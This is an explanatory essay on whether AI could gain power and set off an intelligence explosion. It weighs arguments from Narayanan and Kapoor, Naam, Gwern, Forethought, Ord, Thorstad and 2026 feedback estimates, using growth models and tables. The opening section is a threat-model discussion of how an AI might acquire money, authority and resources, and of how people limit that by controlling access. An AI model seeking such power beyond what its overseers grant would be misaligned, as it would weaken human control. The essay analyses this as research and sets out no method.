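Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to beat people by a wide margin at only a few real tasks. They think discussions of superintelligence focus too much on intelligence and too little on practical power. Like Henrich, they attribute humanity's power mainly to accumulated knowledge and tools. On this view, an AI's power comes from the money, machines, legal authority and allies it can use, and people can limit that power by controlling its access to these resources, however intelligent it is.

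Everyday politics supports the view that greater intelligence doesn't by itself bring power. Presidents and generals are rarely the cleverest people in their countries, and a physicist who is far cleverer than a president can't order an army to move. The president's power depends on millions of people who obey because they expect everyone else to obey, and on laws and habits that took centuries to form. Thought alone, however good, can't quickly reproduce those expectations, laws and habits.

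The usual reply is that intelligence is itself a way of getting resources. Gwern notes that humans control a large share of the energy flowing through the living world because of their intelligence. Early humans had no more money or machines than chimpanzees did. But humans gained that control by sharing knowledge over many generations, so their example is weak evidence of how fast a single agent could do the same.

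Resources decide contests in the short run, but greater ability can win later if a newcomer keeps earning very high returns as it gets richer. Suppose an incumbent has $1 trillion that grows by 5 per cent a year, and an extremely able newcomer has $1 million. The newcomer would need about 39 years to catch up if it earned 50 per cent a year, and about six years if it multiplied its money tenfold every year.

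Such returns usually fall as the sums grow. The developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on prediction markets couldn't have done the same with $35 billion, because those markets don't hold nearly enough money. Incumbents also react once they feel threatened, and some resources aren't for sale. At present, an AI can't legally own property or hold office, so the money it earns and the authority it exercises belong to a person or company.

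However, an AI may not need to acquire resources from scratch. The software company let its developers use AI without limit because it expected to profit, and within months automated tools were reviewing more of its code than people were. This happened without any AI outwitting anyone. If AI keeps proving useful, companies and governments may give it control over budgets and decisions far faster than any newcomer could earn it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can refuse, but a company that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't.

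## Would diminishing returns stop AI from improving itself?

Diminishing returns are less of an obstacle when the output of a process becomes part of its input. A company that uses its AI for AI research gets more research labour out of every improvement. Each further improvement may take more labour than the last, but the supply of labour may grow faster still. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on this reinvestment, so it depends on how quickly the labour grows compared with how quickly the research gets harder.

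### Naam's 70 per cent

In 2014 Naam argued that the research would get harder too quickly for AI to keep improving itself. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he concludes that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

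The figure seems to come from a square root. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, the AI can solve a design problem of difficulty 2, which gives its successor an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is 70 per cent of the AI's. But by the same rule, the team could not have built the AI, because designing a mind of intelligence 2 has difficulty 4. If the team did build it, an intelligence of 1 must be enough to solve a problem of difficulty 4. The AI, with twice the intelligence, can then solve one of difficulty 8, and its successor will have an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83, which is 141 per cent of the AI's.

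Naam's follow-up post starts from this more consistent assumption, that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. The generations then run

1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, …

and approach 4 without ever reaching it. This is a better argument than the one about 70 per cent, since the AI does improve itself but soon runs out of steam.

Gwern replies that an AI could always make a successor as intelligent as itself by copying its own files. He also notes that Naam gives every generation the same amount of computation. If each generation had ten times as much, and the extra copies divided the work perfectly, the sequence would approach 40 instead of 4. On this view, quadratic difficulty means that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, but the AI can keep improving itself as long as it can get more machines.

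The sequence also assumes that every generation designs its successor from scratch. If each one instead builds on the existing design, going from an intelligence of 10 to 11 takes 21 units of work (11² − 10²), and going from 100 to 101 takes 201. The second step is about ten times as much work, but a mind of intelligence 100 works ten times as fast, so both steps take about the same time. Intelligence then rises at a steady pace, without exploding or reaching a ceiling, even on fixed hardware. Naam's conclusion therefore depends at least as much on whether each generation starts from scratch as on how hard the work is.

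Naam says the AI he describes lacks "escape velocity". Gwern answers that Good never required growth to continue forever, and that improvement matters if it stops anywhere above the human level. This overstates his case, because an AI that stopped slightly above the human level would change much less than one that stopped far above it.

### More researchers against harder ideas

Recent models use the number of researchers instead of units of intelligence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which AIs do all the research and the hardware never changes. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, running an AI takes half as much computing power, so the same hardware can run two. The next doubling of efficiency takes more papers, because the AIs have already found the easy improvements.

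| Doubling of efficiency | AIs at work | Papers needed if ideas get much harder | Time taken | Papers needed if ideas get slightly harder | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Returns to research diminish in both cases, but progress slows down if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and speeds up if it takes only one and a half times as many. If the second pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The pace would stay constant only if the number of papers needed doubled each time, as the number of AIs does.

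Ord starts from a more general model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms and L is the amount of research labour, then

increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. When AIs do the research, the amount of labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency:

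L = C × A

Putting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the last exponent determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. When λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates without new hardware. When λ is smaller than β, progress slows.

Suppose λ is 0.6. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which alone makes progress 52 per cent faster (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52). If β is 0.4, the greater difficulty of finding ideas reduces that speed by 24 per cent, and progress is still 15 per cent faster than before. If β is 0.8, the reduction is 43 per cent, and progress is 13 per cent slower than before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

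| | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Forethought expresses the same threshold as a ratio, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. In the notation above r is λ/β, so the first row has an r of 1.5 and the last has 0.75. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold but other values.)

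Even if r is below 1, progress could be fast for a while if it starts fast enough. Forethought estimates that a company with enough computing power to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. That many researchers might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress would slow with each doubling, but efficiency would still rise about thirtyfold in less than a year.

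Ord warns that the equations describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the same AI keeps getting cheaper to run, rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats this as something like a lower bound, since AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. But having more AIs helps only if they can find the next idea. He also doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's methods succeed in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

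### Estimates of the ratio

Most estimates of r come from research by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho at Epoch AI. They compared how fast algorithms became more efficient with how fast the amount of research on them grew. Forethought reports their central estimates.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
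| Satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates of r are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The range for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant to today's AI, is 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

Forethought then adjusts the figures upwards. It suggests that r might double because methods that improve a model after its main training multiply the gains from better training, and might double again because of new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are rough judgements, and without them the central estimate for image recognition wouldn't be far above the threshold.

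The amount of research is the least reliable part of the data. Epoch AI estimated it from the number of researchers in a field, which misses ideas from other fields. For example, nearly all language models rely on residual connections, a technique that made very deep networks practical for image recognition. Counting only language researchers would leave out that work. Researchers' average ability may also have changed as the field grew. And the estimate for image recognition concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a computer can run at once depends on the compute needed to run a model.

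Computing power also grew throughout the period, which let researchers run more and larger experiments every year. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates may therefore be due to their computers. To allow for this, Forethought lowers its estimate for fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both a rapid acceleration and a steady slowdown.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

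An AI company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips to test their ideas on. How much this limit matters depends on how well research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure such replaceability with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. An elasticity above 1 means that one input can largely make up for a lack of the other.

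Suppose that computing power for experiments stays fixed, the two inputs start out equally important, and the number of researchers grows a millionfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, total research effort would less than double. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the result depends on how much each input contributes. If researchers account for a third of the total and computing for two thirds, a million times as many researchers produce a hundred times the effort (the cube root of a million). Then r would fall to a third of its previous value, and Forethought's range of 1 to 4 would become about 0.3 to 1.3.

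In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. When they counted the raw amount, the elasticity was about 2.6. Computing had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies had responded by buying far more of it per researcher.

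In the other version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best model. These had become more expensive because the best models had grown. The mix of researchers and experiments hardly changed with the price, giving an estimated elasticity of −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but zero was well within the margin of error. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

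Whitfill and Wu thought the second version more plausible, but it depends heavily on how much computing power each company used for research, which they didn't know. They assumed that it was always the same multiple of what the company used for training, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

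Forethought gives several reasons why fixed hardware might not be such a severe limit. With better algorithms, both experiments and AI researchers need less computing power, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. AIs could also plan experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

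These arguments are strongest if small experiments show what will work at a large scale. The prediction for GPT-4 extended a trend in methods that OpenAI already understood, which is easier than predicting whether a new method will work at a large scale. The transformer, for example, had only a small advantage when trained with little compute, so small experiments can miss the best ideas. And if companies use every gain in efficiency to train larger models, testing an idea at the size of the latest model never gets cheaper.

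Forethought itself also notes that every increase in computing power has let researchers try methods that nobody could have tested before, including some easy improvements. With fixed hardware, researchers would no longer gain easy improvements this way, so ideas might become harder to find more quickly than in the past.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could continue long enough, even if it began. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) defines the hypothesis as the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

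One of Ord's examples is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the trend closely and predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A formula can fit accelerating growth for decades and then fail completely, which is a good reason not to extend one over many orders of magnitude. It is a weaker reason to ignore the growth before the levelling off. Ord notes that people who use such models generally expect them to stop working at some point.

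Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field. In the United States, each billion dollars of research (after inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because the industry put vastly more people and money into research.

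The chip example supports sceptics less than it seems to, because research productivity can fall enormously in a field where reinvestment would still have caused an explosion. If chips improved at a constant pace while research became eighteen times less productive, research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, or 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, chips doubled about 21.5 times, at a rate of once every two years. That implies an r of about 5, far above the threshold, and Forethought reports similar estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware. Chips didn't cause an explosion because people did the research, and faster chips didn't increase the number of people.

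The drug and crop figures may well give a lower r, and AI software might turn out to resemble those fields. But the models that predict an explosion already allow for ideas getting harder to find, so a sceptic has to show that the difficulty rises faster than AI labour grows.

Thorstad reasonably demands strong evidence for the hypothesis he defines, in which machines end up as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice. We need less evidence to take a smaller acceleration seriously. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, the world would get a decade of advances every year.

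### The time each cycle takes

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined what would have happened if computers had done the chip research. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, researchers running on the new machines work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

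No factory could keep up with this. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes an improvement to start helping with the next one. Standard growth equations leave out this delay because they treat the feedback as continuous, but someone has to finish designing and training a new model before it can do any research.

Suppose no cycle in Solomonoff's example could be shorter than three months. The first four doublings would still take 3.75 years. But after four years computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast, and after five years they would be 512 times as fast. Speed would continue to grow at a constant rate of sixteenfold a year.

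Ord proves a more general version of this. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. If cycles have any minimum length, this is impossible, however much each one adds. Growth could still accelerate, because each cycle might multiply ability by more than the one before. He therefore thinks people have been too quick to equate accelerating growth with growth towards infinity.

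The pace also depends on the length of the cycle. An AI that doubles its ability in every generation will improve fourfold in a year if a generation takes six months, and about 4,000-fold if it takes one month. According to Ord, replacing the most advanced chipmaking technology may take decades and improving the main training of a model takes months, while an AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds. But the shortest cycles affect only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

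Forethought replies that training itself can become faster. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could train its next model with ten times the effective compute and still finish in a third of the time. Companies can do this repeatedly, but each repetition saves less time because training is already shorter. Ord expects growth during an intelligence explosion to speed up while training cycles get shorter, continue at a constant high rate once they reach their minimum length, and then level off as the AI approaches some ceiling.

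### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September 2026 of how strong the loop had become. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their test multiplies three responses:

efficiency to research effort × research effort to ability × ability to efficiency

Each term is the percentage change in the first quantity it names when the second rises by 1 per cent. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of these terms is greater than 1.

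They assume that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, because both seem to have been tripling every year. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which each extra point takes roughly 15 per cent more effective compute. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Judging by reports of how much AI helps engineers, the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

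Feedback of this strength would still speed up progress. A product of about 0.6 means that each gain in efficiency leads, through better AI researchers, to a further gain about 0.6 times as large. If outside research inputs kept growing at the same rate and training compute stayed fixed, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.4 times as fast as it would without feedback, and then continue at that pace. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of the company's own use of AI, is therefore compatible with feedback below the threshold.

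The conclusion depends heavily on the growth rates assumed for algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite Ho's estimate of ten times. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by AI coding systems had increased a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year. The table gives the threshold for other values.

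| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 11% |

If Ho's figure were used and nothing else changed, the estimated gain of 9 per cent would be above the threshold. The gain is also uncertain because it relies on engineers' own reports. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at about four. Code output is an even less reliable guide. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each engineer adds per day at Anthropic, but on GitHub a far larger rise in code brought only about 30 per cent more releases.

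In a July note about an earlier version of the paper, published by METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ord goes further and argues that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether growth will explode, because the relationship may change later. He would still treat a product above 1 as some evidence that an explosion was under way.

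Direct tests suggest that AI has been better at some parts of the research than others. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that METR estimated each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work. That adds up to nearly three years of full-time work for one person, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the record version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 of computing each, and they made only small contributions.

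This was a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches will speed up the harvest for a while, but people must still pick the rest. If later models can find harder improvements, each may bring another burst of progress.

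Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts" and describe two ways one could end. Some methods are already close to their limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Other methods speed up only part of the work, so Amdahl's law limits the total gain until someone speeds up the rest.

They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. An AI could improve rapidly at AI research but much more slowly at everything else. This distinction may explain why the latest evidence seems contradictory. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was in well-defined tasks, while the slower trend that Naam cites from inside OpenAI covers messier work. The faster trend is the better guide to how strong the feedback will become if AI research mostly consists of problems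 that a computer can check, but the slower trend is better if research depends mainly on choosing which problems to work on.

Real companies also add hardware over time. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this financial loop adds to the feedback from research. It could make progress accelerate even if the software loop alone never did. But its speed depends on how fast companies can raise money, connect power supplies and build data centres, all of which take longer than changing a program.
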